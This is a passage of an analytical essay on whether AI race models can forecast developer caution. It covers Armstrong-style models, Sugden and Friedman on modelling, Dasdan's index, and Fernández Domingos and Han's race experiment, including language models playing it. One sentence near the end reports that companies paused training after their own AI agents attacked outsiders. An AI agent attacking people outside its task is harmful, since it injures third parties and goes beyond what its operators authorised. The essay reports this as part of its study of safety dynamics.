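Others underestimated how much AI would speed up its own development. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They also concluded that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Extending the earlier trend would also have underestimated the pace.

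These misses may be smaller than they look. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate. METR also warned that its measure, which covers easily checked tasks, could exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

Forecasters may also have erred in the other direction, depending on the measure. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, described very rapid progress. According to thezvi, METR's findings put Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Naam looks at the length of research task that OpenAI's agents can reliably complete, and finds progress far behind the scenario. The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his own estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, before either comparison.

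All of these forecasts are about what AI can do. Getting every one of them right would be little evidence that a forecaster can predict when a company will delay a release or a government will sign a treaty.

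## When a model justifies a prediction

To forecast how careful AI developers will be, we need some account of how they make decisions. Race models provide a highly simplified one. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have a capability, a safety level and a dislike of losing, but no employees, customers or regulators. Economists and philosophers have long argued about how such a simple model can support a claim about the world, and their answers lead to different judgments of the race models.

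### Judging a model by its predictions

In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by how well it predicts, however unrealistic its assumptions are. His example was an expert billiard player. We can predict his shots by assuming that he works out every angle with the correct formulas, even though he doesn't. Blackford quotes the passage in *Economists Should Stop Defending Milton Friedman’s Pseudo-science* to attack it. But Friedman had a reason to trust the assumption, since a player who couldn't make roughly the right shots would never have become an expert. He argued similarly that firms act as if they maximised profits, since those that don't tend to go out of business.

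By this standard, the test is whether developers take fewer precautions when a rival gets closer, as Armstrong and colleagues' formula implies, even though no developer sets its safety level by solving an equation. Hill and Stein found that biologists did worse work under stronger competition, which gives some support for the direction of the effect. However, the model's main output is a probability of disaster, and there is no record to compare it with. Friedman's reason for trusting unrealistic assumptions doesn't apply either. Billiard players improve over thousands of shots, but nobody has yet finished a race to superintelligence, so developers who race badly can't have been corrected or removed by experience. Lucas warned that even a model with a good record could mislead us after a change of policy.

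### Credible worlds

*Credible Worlds* (Sugden 2000) defends models that make hardly any testable predictions, such as George Akerlof's 1970 model of used cars. In Akerlof's model, owners know how good their own cars are, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to change hands.

Suppose the price is $1,000 and the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from zero upwards. Only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell. The average car on sale is therefore worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same thing happens at any other price, so no cars are sold.

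People do buy used cars in real markets, and Akerlof gave almost no evidence about those markets. Sugden argues that Akerlof described an imaginary market rather than a simplified picture of a real one, and that we infer from it that real markets have a weaker form of the same tendency. The inference is stronger when the imaginary world is a more credible account of what could have been true. In a passage quoted in *Introduction on Modeling*, Sugden adds that the assumptions must "cohere with what is known about causal processes in the real world".

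Sugden finds three claims in arguments like Akerlof's: that the outcome occurs, that the supposed cause is present, and that the cause tends to produce the outcome. Akerlof's model supports only the third. Armstrong and colleagues' model can likewise support the claim that a large prize tends to make developers careless, but we need separate evidence that such a prize exists and that developers are becoming careless. Brundage's finding that testing periods have shrunk is evidence that developers are becoming careless.

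Some results of Armstrong and colleagues' model are easy to believe, such as two closely matched teams each skimping a little on safety. It is much harder to believe that equal teams would give up all their precautions. We should therefore infer from the model that close competition tends to reduce precautions in real races, but not that it eliminates them. Akerlof's readers draw a similarly limited conclusion from his model when they infer that buyers' ignorance lowers the quality of used cars on sale.

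The weakness of Sugden's account is that credibility is a matter of judgement. Hoyningen-Huene notes in *Sugden on Economic Models* that the inference depends on a "significant similarity" between the model world and the real one. People who already expect a race will probably find the similarity more significant than people who don't.

### Models as fables

In a later paper, *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, Sugden accepts that many modellers see their work as exploring concepts. The economist Ariel Rubinstein goes further and compares models to fables. A fable takes place in an invented world and can clarify something about ours, but people don't use it to predict what will happen.

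The two-player game in the August 2026 post works well as a fable. It corrects a mistake in Hunter Ash's reasoning by showing, without any measurements, that fear of coming second can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. More generally, one consistent story in which self-interested competitors stop is enough to refute the claim that self-interest always forces competitors to race.

The same model can't show that real competitors will stop. Models can also lead to opposite conclusions, as Tan's and Fudenberg and Koh's do.

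### When different models agree

The biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that if several models simplify a problem in different ways and still give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on the simplifications. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, many different models of predators and prey imply that a poison that kills both will raise the ratio of prey to predators.

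In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models guarantees a result only if we know that one of the models is true. If they are all false, they could all be wrong in the same way, and models of the same problem are rarely independent. Michael Weisberg replied in 2006 that comparing models can still identify the shared feature that produces the result. We can then predict that the result will occur if that feature is present.

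In all the race models, a large prize pressures developers to take less care. But the models also all assume that taking less care helps a developer get ahead. If careful developers instead attracted so many customers and skilled staff that they finished first, the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model would all choose complete safety. Because the models share this assumption, their agreement is no evidence for it.

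Agreement among models that share an assumption can add little support for a prediction. Suppose the models all assume that carelessness helps developers win, and we think there is a 50% chance that this is true. If it is, one imperfect model makes us 80% confident that developers will cut precautions. If it isn't, we put the chance at 30%, since they might still do so to save money. Our overall estimate is 55%. If ten more models removed every doubt except the one about the shared assumption, the 80% would become 100%, but the overall estimate would rise only to 65%. To go higher, we would need evidence about the assumption itself.

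#### How to find a shared assumption

We can list each model's assumptions, look for any that never change, and then look for a model that drops them.

| Common assumption | A model without it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors choose only once | Fudenberg and Koh | Self-interested firms may stop or slow down |
| The higher score always wins | Emery-Xu and colleagues | Equal rivals no longer give up all their precautions |
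| Precautions use up resources | Polborn | More competitors can mean less pressure on safety |
| Less care helps a developer get ahead | None of the race models above | Unknown |

Checking where a model came from also helps show how much independent support a prediction has. Cimpeanu and colleagues put Han and colleagues' race model on networks, and Bova and colleagues use Armstrong and colleagues' formula, so these four papers provide closer to two independent results than four.

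Unstated assumptions are harder to find, and arguments about AI contain many of them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to reconstruct the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated, but only 9% of their factual ones. These figures depend partly on the method, because the models filled in the gaps by assuming that each speaker meant to be coherent.

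Anyone can find an argument's missing premises by hand, by writing it out and asking what else must be true for its conclusion to follow. With a forecast from a race model, the missing premise is often that the real competitors have the payoffs in the model's payoff table. Whether they do is an empirical question, and Koçak and colleagues find that disputes about existential risk are mostly about such questions. Guests on opposite sides disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, not values.

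### Correct theorems with unmeasured inputs

A theorem is valid if its conclusion follows from its assumptions. Calibrating a model means measuring its parameters so that it gives definite numbers for a real case. This may be impossible even if the model's theorems are valid.

Armstrong and colleagues' formula is valid. With full information and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, Δ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so a team needs one extra unit of capability to offset complete safety. A lead of 0.2 is a fifth of that. If we measure both in time, the safety level implied by a three-month lead depends on how many months complete safety would take.

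| Time that complete safety would take | Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 0% |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 75% |
| 10 years | 0.025 | 97.5% |

The theorem is equally correct in every row, and nobody knows which row we are in.

When several inputs are uncertain, the way we summarise them can change an estimate severalfold, even with no new data. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three steps, and that the chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average chance of catastrophe is 12.5%, but half the combinations put it below 1%. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* argues that averages mislead when uncertainty is this wide, and gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. But the average is the right figure for someone who has to make one decision, because most of the expected harm comes from the worst combination.

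Engineers can use precise targets when they have the data. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no such threshold makes sense yet for AI alignment, which lacks base rates, well-defined ways of failing and stable conditions.

### A number for the AI race

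Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, nevertheless reports an index of how hard it is to coordinate on AI. The paper argues that long working hours and the AI race are both "structural tragedies", which meet five conditions:

1. Several players decide independently.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage is a dominant strategy.
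4. Everyone would prefer universal restraint to universal advantage-seeking.
5. Agreements are very hard to enforce.

Dasdan proves that, under these conditions, the only equilibrium is for every player to seek an advantage. The proof is correct, but the third condition implies this result almost immediately. The first four conditions describe a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players, so the theorem can't establish whether the AI race is one.

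It is easy to misjudge whether a case meets a model's conditions. Dasdan lists bank runs among the cases that meet all five, arguing that depositors gain by withdrawing if others might withdraw. But depositors who expect everyone else to leave their money in the bank have no reason to rush. Withdrawing is therefore not a dominant strategy, and a bank run is closer to a stag hunt.

Dasdan calculates the index by rating each of five conditions as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000), multiplying the ratings and taking the fifth root. The AI race is rated high on two conditions and extreme on three, so its index is 3,981. Climate change, nuclear rivalry and bank runs each get 1,000. Dasdan concludes that governing advanced AI is "orders-of-magnitude" harder than these, but its index is only about four times theirs. Dasdan also gives today's AI competition an index of about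 1,000, although the ratings listed for it produce 1,585.

The ratings are Dasdan's judgements, and Dasdan admits that the tenfold steps between them are somewhat arbitrary. If each grade were worth twice the one below, the AI race would score only 1.5 times as much as climate change. We could equally well number the grades from 1 to 4, which would give the AI race an average of 3.6 and climate change 3.0.

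The rating for enforcement is doubtful, because "extreme" means enforcement is impossible, while Dasdan says elsewhere that monitoring computing power could make verification partly possible. Lowering that rating to "high" would reduce the index to 2,512. The third condition matters far more, because the whole index is zero if any condition is absent. In the August 2026 game, racing is not a dominant strategy if the chance of losing control is above the threshold. People who disagree about that chance therefore disagree about whether the index is 3,981 or 0, and calculating it can't settle the question. The index also rises with the size of the possible disaster, whereas in that game a larger disaster makes a prisoner's dilemma less likely.

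Dasdan calls the index a heuristic meant for comparison and asks for criticism. The five conditions are useful as a checklist, but turning them into a number adds no evidence.

### Herders who changed the rules

The first case on Dasdan's list is the tragedy of the commons, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin described in 1968. Suppose ten herders share a pasture. An extra cow earns its owner 1 but destroys grazing worth 3, a loss of 0.3 for each herder. The owner's net gain is 0.7, whatever the others do. If all ten add a cow, each earns 1 but loses 3. Hardin concluded that freedom in a commons ruins everyone, and that the remedy was to divide the pasture into private property or have an authority restrict its use.

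The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which the users had found another remedy. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined people who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for offenders. In the example above, if he caught half of the offenders, any fine above 1.4 would make breaking the rule unprofitable.

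At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for the fishing sites and moved one site along each day. A fisher who took someone else's site would meet the person whose turn it was, so enforcing the rule took almost no effort.

Hardin's arithmetic was correct, but he treated the payoffs as fixed when the herders could change them. Ostrom found that communities tended to manage a shared resource successfully when it was clear who could use it, the users helped make the rules, someone accountable to them monitored its use, and penalties began small and grew with repeated offences.

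Hardin's logic held where these features were missing. Ostrom's examples of failure include the fisheries of Bodrum and the Bay of Izmir, where more boats competed in several separate groups. On the high seas, whalers killed nearly all the Antarctic's blue whales. A 1946 convention set up a commission to limit the catch, but member states could exempt themselves from a limit by objecting to it, and Soviet fleets secretly broke the rules. In 1998 Hardin wrote that he should have specified an "unmanaged" commons.

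The leading AI developers are few and know each other, like the herders of Törbel, and those in the same country share a government. Competition between the United States and China is more like whaling. Penalties that start small and grow over time would also be little use against a state whose first offence was to build a superintelligence. Ostrom's evidence therefore shows that competitors can escape a bad game, but not that these competitors will.

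### Probabilities of catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that neither past cases nor theory can give a usable probability of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to losing control of a superintelligence. Scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones nobody has seen because the same physics applies to both, but no comparable theory exists for technology and government.

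The remaining basis for a prediction is judgement, and experts' judgements vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasters said almost zero.

We can't use track records to decide whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster could exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, yet with a common method of scoring forecasts, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better.

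The best reply is that governments have to decide anyway, and a decision not to act also depends on an estimate. One reader of the essay objected that if nobody can tell how large the risk is, nobody can be confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI is unnecessary. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) adds that people understand words such as "negligible" very differently, and that numbers make it easier to see what would change someone's mind.

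Using numbers also makes it easier to notice inconsistencies that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide, including one of Hickman's own. In her example, someone puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a severe AI-assisted cyberattack, which they think has a 1% chance of happening. A 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, so the original estimate should have been at least ten times higher.

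A rough estimate can also be enough to decide on a policy. Suppose a measure would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would do 1,000 times as much damage as the measure costs. The measure is worth taking if the risk is above 0.1%. The median expert and the median forecaster both put the risk above that, so both should support it. If the damage were only 100 times the cost, the threshold would be 1%, and they would disagree about whether to take the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is therefore strongest against expensive policies. They also argue that a government owes the public an explanation for such policies.

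Critics are right that nobody can derive a probability of catastrophe from the race models, because those models assume how dangerous a technology is and derive how people respond to it. Their argument is much weaker against conditional predictions, such as the claim that developers will test less when a rival is close behind.

### Can a structural argument fail?

Critics often call structural arguments unfalsifiable, as Barnett and colleagues do in the title *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could prove it wrong. If a conditional prediction fails, the person who made it can always say that the conditions weren't met. And if a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it.

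Sugden notes that Akerlof's paper looks like pseudo-science by Popper's standard. Akerlof counts as support both the markets that resemble his model and the guarantees and brand names that stop other markets from resembling it. Writers on AI races can do the same by treating haste as proof of competitive pressure and a safety agreement as proof that developers are struggling against that pressure.

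Dasdan says what would refute the framework, including a verified voluntary pause of at least 12 months by the major developers. This makes the prediction falsifiable, but the lack of a pause would support the framework only weakly. Suppose the probability of no pause is 95% if developers are trapped in a structural tragedy and 90% if they simply think the danger is small. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing no pause would raise the probability of the first only from 50% to 51%.

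Navaie argues that safety claims should have to survive severe tests, which a false claim would probably fail. Dasdan's main evidence about AI is that Russia and Ukraine went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years of the 2022 invasion, despite earlier international talks on controlling such weapons. This is not a severe test, because two countries at war would have built more weapons under almost any theory. It is therefore weak evidence about whether competitors at peace can hold back.

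Researchers can put a structural argument to a severe test if it predicts events before the end of the race that rival explanations don't predict. For example, if competition shortens safety testing, developers should spend less time on it when a competitor is about to release a model and more when a law binds every developer equally. If testing is short because developers think their models are safe, neither change should make much difference.

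### Tests for a structural prediction

- **Conditions.** Is there evidence that the real competitors have the payoffs, information and beliefs that the model gives them?
- **Robustness.** Does the conclusion survive when we drop each assumption in turn, especially those that every model shares?
- **Calibration.** If the conclusion depends on a number nobody has measured, does it hold over the whole plausible range?
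- **Rules.** What stops the competitors from changing the game?
- **Risk of failure.** Did the author say beforehand what would count against the prediction, and would a rival explanation predict something different?
- **Independent checking.** Has anyone else checked the central claim? In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its own.

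## Experiments that test the race models

Researchers test what race models assume about behaviour by paying people to play a small version of the game and comparing their choices with the model's predictions.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, adapted the game from Han's earlier evolutionary model. They recruited people online, paired them at random and told each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, both participants chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. The participant who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and a tied pair split the points.

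Players also earned a small payoff each round. If both played safe, they got 1 point each, and if both played unsafe, they got 2 each. If only one played unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the safe player got 0.6.

Only players who won or tied risked a setback from unsafe development, which would cost them all their points. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. In the 60% version, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

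A race lasts nine rounds on average, which gives these expected payoffs for players who never change their choice.

| A player's choice and its rival's | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always unsafe against a safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always safe against an unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

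At 10%, being unsafe is a dominant strategy, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt.

Participants could also change their choice during the race, which makes a trusting player easy to exploit. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe move wins by half a step. Even in the 90% version, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so a player who makes it earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe.

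### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting any data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, participants played unsafely 56% of the time at both risk levels.

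The researchers added the 10% version later, after an updated model predicted that a lower risk would make a clearer difference. Participants in this version acted unsafely 64% of the time. That is a modest success for the updated model, but the groups took part on different dates and differed in other ways. For example, 69% of participants in the 10% version were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. Once the analysis accounts for nationality and other personal characteristics, the difference between the versions is no longer statistically significant.

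The other findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for these patterns after the main hypotheses had failed. The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people from the second round onward.

The clearest pattern is that people were more likely to play unsafely after a rival had done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, a rival's previous unsafe move multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8 (a coefficient of about 0.6). Someone with a 50% chance of choosing unsafely after a rival's safe move would have about a 65% chance after an unsafe one.

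Even this result depends partly on the method. In the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, the coefficient is only 0.28 and just misses statistical significance. That analysis gives each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play. Two people who copy each other will tend to end up with similar rates, so the baseline may absorb some of the copying.

If a player's chance of being unsafe rises from 50% after the other player was safe to 65% after the other was unsafe, players copy each other too weakly to keep both safe. After a round in which both were safe, the chance that both are safe again is 25%. Over many rounds, each would be unsafe about 59% of the time, close to the experiment's average of 58%.

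A participant's first move was a weaker predictor of later choices. Participants who made an unsafe choice first were somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later, but this link was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is also weak. In the fullest analysis, people who were behind were more likely to play unsafely if both players had just been safe, but this result barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.048) and loses it when the analysis leaves out the first move. If a participant had just been unsafe, the estimates show slightly more unsafe play by people who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations and don't isolate the effect of one round on the next.

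### Fitting an evolutionary model

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model. To the three strategies in Han's earlier one (always safe, always unsafe, and safe at first but then copying the rival), it adds a fourth that starts unsafe and then copies. When players compare payoffs, one using strategy B copies one using strategy A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(a − b))),

where a and b are the two strategies' average payoffs and β is the strength of selection. If β is 0, success makes no difference and the chance is always one half. If β is very large, players nearly always copy the more successful strategy.

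At the model's reference point, β is 2, so a player is almost certain to copy a strategy that earns 10 points more. With this value, the model predicts unsafe play 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%, but people's choices did not follow this pattern.

The best fit has a β of 0.01. At this value, a player copies a strategy that earns 10 points more with a probability of only 52.5%, rising to 62% if it earns 50 points more. Players in the fitted model also switch to a random strategy more often than at the reference point. The slight preference for strategies that earn more can add up over many comparisons, so the model still predicts more unsafe play at the lowest risk, as in the experiment.

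This fit only weakly supports the theory. If players picked among the four strategies at random, they would be unsafe half the time at every level of risk, which is close to what people did at 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose the settings to match the data, so the match is not an independent test. The model is more useful for showing that its sharp switch from danger to safety disappears when payoffs influence people only slightly. We should therefore expect real competitors to respond to higher risk more gradually than a model with strong selection predicts.

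### A private risk and a constant rival

A setback in this experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment leaves out the hazard externality, the harm to others that a self-interested developer ignores.

Private risk also protects the losing player, who keeps the points from each round however unsafe both players were. In the 90% version, it can therefore be better to stay half a step behind a reckless rival than to tie with it. Finishing second does not protect anyone from a superintelligence that has escaped control.

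Every participant also had one rival and competed for the same prize, so the experiment can't show how much competition itself increases unsafe play. To find out, researchers would have to compare these players with people who developed the technology alone or competed for a smaller prize. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but Hill and Stein's survey experiment with biologists is better evidence for that advice because it varied the level of competition.

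### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves. They collected 60 playing records for each model and compared them with 340 from the human experiment. Five of the seven models are small or inexpensive, although the full title refers to "frontier" models. Fernández Domingos and Han are co-authors.

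In the first five rounds, people made the unsafe choice 56% of the time. The language models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The next table shows how five of these models responded to risk over the whole race, with 20 playing records for each model at each risk level.

| Player | Unsafe at 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, strong selection | 99% | 98% | 2% |
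| People, after the first round | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

GPT-5.4-nano has nearly the same averages as people, but a rival's last move, the best predictor of what people do next, barely helps predict what GPT-5.4-nano does. Of the other models, Claude Sonnet 5 is closest to people in how much its choices depend on the rival, though it acted unsafely only 22% of the time.

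Claude Opus 5 nearly always made the unsafe choice at a 10% risk and almost never did at 90%. It made the unsafe choice in 33% of decisions overall, which suggests that it was mostly safe at 60% too. At each level of risk, this is the best outcome in the payoff table above for a pair that never changes its choice. But two copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so they can reach this outcome far more easily than two rival companies can.

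People also varied much more than the Claude models. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the records into groups with similar moves. It found eleven groups, and people appeared in all of them. All the Claude Opus 5 records and 93% of the Claude Sonnet 5 records fell into two groups, both of which began with a safe round.

#### More than two players

The study also includes races between three, four or five players, but only with GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. In 180 races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe between 84% and 87% of the time at all three group sizes.

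These figures do not support the idea that more competitors steadily increase the danger, but they are also weak evidence against it. Adding a player also changes the payoffs in each round and lengthens the instructions, and each combination of model, risk and number of players had only ten races.

#### Do the models understand the game?

People had to pass a comprehension test before racing. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed test to one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. The other models may have understood the game better, but we can't tell from their moves alone.

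The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. Pham and colleagues varied how willing the company's executive was said to be to take risks, using six descriptions. Switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to unsafe play.

The same payoffs produced rates from 17% to 83%, so the rules of a race don't determine how language models play it, and a capable player may not find the equilibrium. The results could matter directly if companies let AI agents decide how much testing to do, although whoever wrote the agents' instructions would then have much of the influence. They are poor evidence about human executives, because a model could match people's average while following a different rule.

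### Patent races in the laboratory

Economists tested race models with human players long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2001) tested Harris and Vickers' model of a patent race with several stages. The model predicts that a leader will invest more than a follower and that the race will approach a monopoly as the gap widens. Neither happened in the experiment. Tied competitors did invest more near the end, as predicted, but this may only have reflected a general tendency to invest more as the race went on. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave limited support to the model.

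A later experiment fits its theory better. In Kassab and Xie (2025), *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, pairs of participants chose between no effort, low effort and high effort until one of them reached a target. In equilibrium, players who are level both choose high effort, and a player at least two steps behind gives up. Participants did try hardest when level and least when behind. Each person took part in ten races, and behaviour moved closer to the equilibrium in the second half of the sessions.

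These followers eased off, but Fernández Domingos and Han report that people who were behind took more risks. The difference may arise because a follower in a patent race pays for effort even if it fails, and so saves money by giving up, whereas unsafe development costs the loser nothing in the AI race game. A company that is far behind might likewise stop paying for enormous data centres but skip more safety tests, because skipping them costs little.

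Kassab and Xie also describe two earlier experiments that bear on AI races. In Silipo's 2005 experiment, players could cooperate on research. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped as they approached the finishing line. This fits Abraham and colleagues' model, in which agreements are hardest to sustain when both sides think AGI is close. In Breitmoser and colleagues' 2010 experiment, players responded less to changes in the payoffs than the equilibrium implied. Their behaviour was fitted well by a model in which players usually choose better options but make mistakes, which resembles the weak selection in the AI race experiment.

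### Game theorists, students and role-players

A model that describes laboratory players well may not help anyone forecast a real conflict. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, looked for evidence that game theory does help and found opinions but no tests. He gave game theorists descriptions of six real conflicts and asked them to choose the most likely decision from a list. A second group made the same forecasts using unaided judgement. A third group role-played the parties in the conflicts, and Green used their decisions as forecasts.

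The 21 game theorists did better than unaided judgement but worse than the role-players. In the five conflicts in which the parties interacted, however, the theorists were right 28% of the time, compared with 27% for students using unaided judgement, according to *Role Play Works*.

*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green 2004) extended the comparison to eight conflicts. The table also includes a result from Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, for people who compared a conflict with similar past cases in a structured way.

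| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Game theorists | 31% |
| Students using unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured comparison with past cases | 45% |
| Role-players acting out the conflict | 62% |

Game theorists may have done badly because a written description of a conflict doesn't include the payoffs. They had to guess what each side wanted, whereas role-players had to respond to offers and threats from another person. Someone who used a race model to predict whether a government will sign a particular treaty would also have to guess what the government wants.

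Green didn't test conditional predictions, such as the claim that developers will take less care as a rival gets closer. The study also covered only eight conflicts, however many forecasts people made about each. A method that was always right about five of them and always wrong about the other three would score about 62% too.

### Simulation games about AI

If role-playing forecasts conflicts fairly well, it might also help forecast the AI race. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2025) describes a similar exercise, drawing on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. Races in these games tended to be destabilising. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust, and cybersecurity and sudden crises could change the course of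 a game.

Unlike the players in the laboratory races, these teams could negotiate, so the game is better for discovering moves that a payoff table leaves out. But the designers decide how quickly AI improves and how dangerous it is, so the frequency of disasters in the game is not evidence about the real risk. The findings are also based on the facilitators' experience running the sessions, not a controlled comparison of different rules.

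Green could compare his role-players' decisions with those of the real parties, but nobody can yet do this for a game about superintelligence. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020) adds that role-playing forecasts best when two parties in conflict are responding to large changes. A dispute between the United States and China over a sudden advance in AI might fit that description, but a race among many companies, investors and governments fits it less well.

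### Can such players stand in for boards and governments?

Green's role-playing experiments provide the best evidence that ordinary people can stand in for powerful ones. The student role-players' decisions matched those of the real parties about twice as often as the game theorists' forecasts did. Green also found that expertise didn't appear to make forecasters more accurate, although experts had expected it to. A person's position in a conflict may therefore shape their decisions more than their experience does.

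However, Green's students received a role with particular interests and a conflict to resolve. The online players received a list of payoffs and two buttons labelled "SAFE" and "UNSAFE". They couldn't talk to their rivals, make an agreement or ask a regulator to bind them both. The results are therefore weak evidence of what executives would do if they had those options.

The stakes were also far lower than in a real AI race. The main prize was worth £2, and participants who completed the experiment received another £2 whatever happened in the race. Some may have taken a 60% risk because losing hardly mattered, or because risk made the game more interesting. A government that feared extinction could be far more cautious, though one that also feared domination by its rival might not be. Paying participants more would make the choice more serious, but an experiment cannot expose them to extinction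 or domination.

A company's decision also involves many people. Engineers, lawyers and directors could catch a mistake that one online player would make, or they could each assume that someone else was responsible for safety. Fernández Domingos and Han's players decided alone, in two minutes at most, so the experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger.

Experience could also matter, since players moved towards the equilibrium as they repeated Kassab and Xie's race, whereas the online players ran the AI race only once. A company that has released many models and watched its rivals do the same may respond to payoffs more consistently than a beginner. In that case, the very weak selection in the fitted model would underestimate how strongly incentives affect companies. But a company would still be a beginner at the last step of a race to superintelligence, because releasing products gives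 it no practice at that step.

Some findings are therefore more likely than others to apply to companies. The figure of 56% unsafe play comes from one game with one set of payoffs, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often companies will cut corners. The tendency to copy a rival has broader support, because people also do this in many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments with other payoffs. It is reasonable to guess that executives do it too, but this needs to be checked against what companies do when a rival cuts its testing or delays a release.

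## What AI companies and governments have done, set against the predictions

During 2026 the leading AI companies loosened one safety pledge, paused parts of their training after their own agents attacked outsiders, and asked governments to slow the whole industry. We can use these decisions as a rough test of the race models on real competitors, but only if we first write down what each account predicts.

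### What each account predicts

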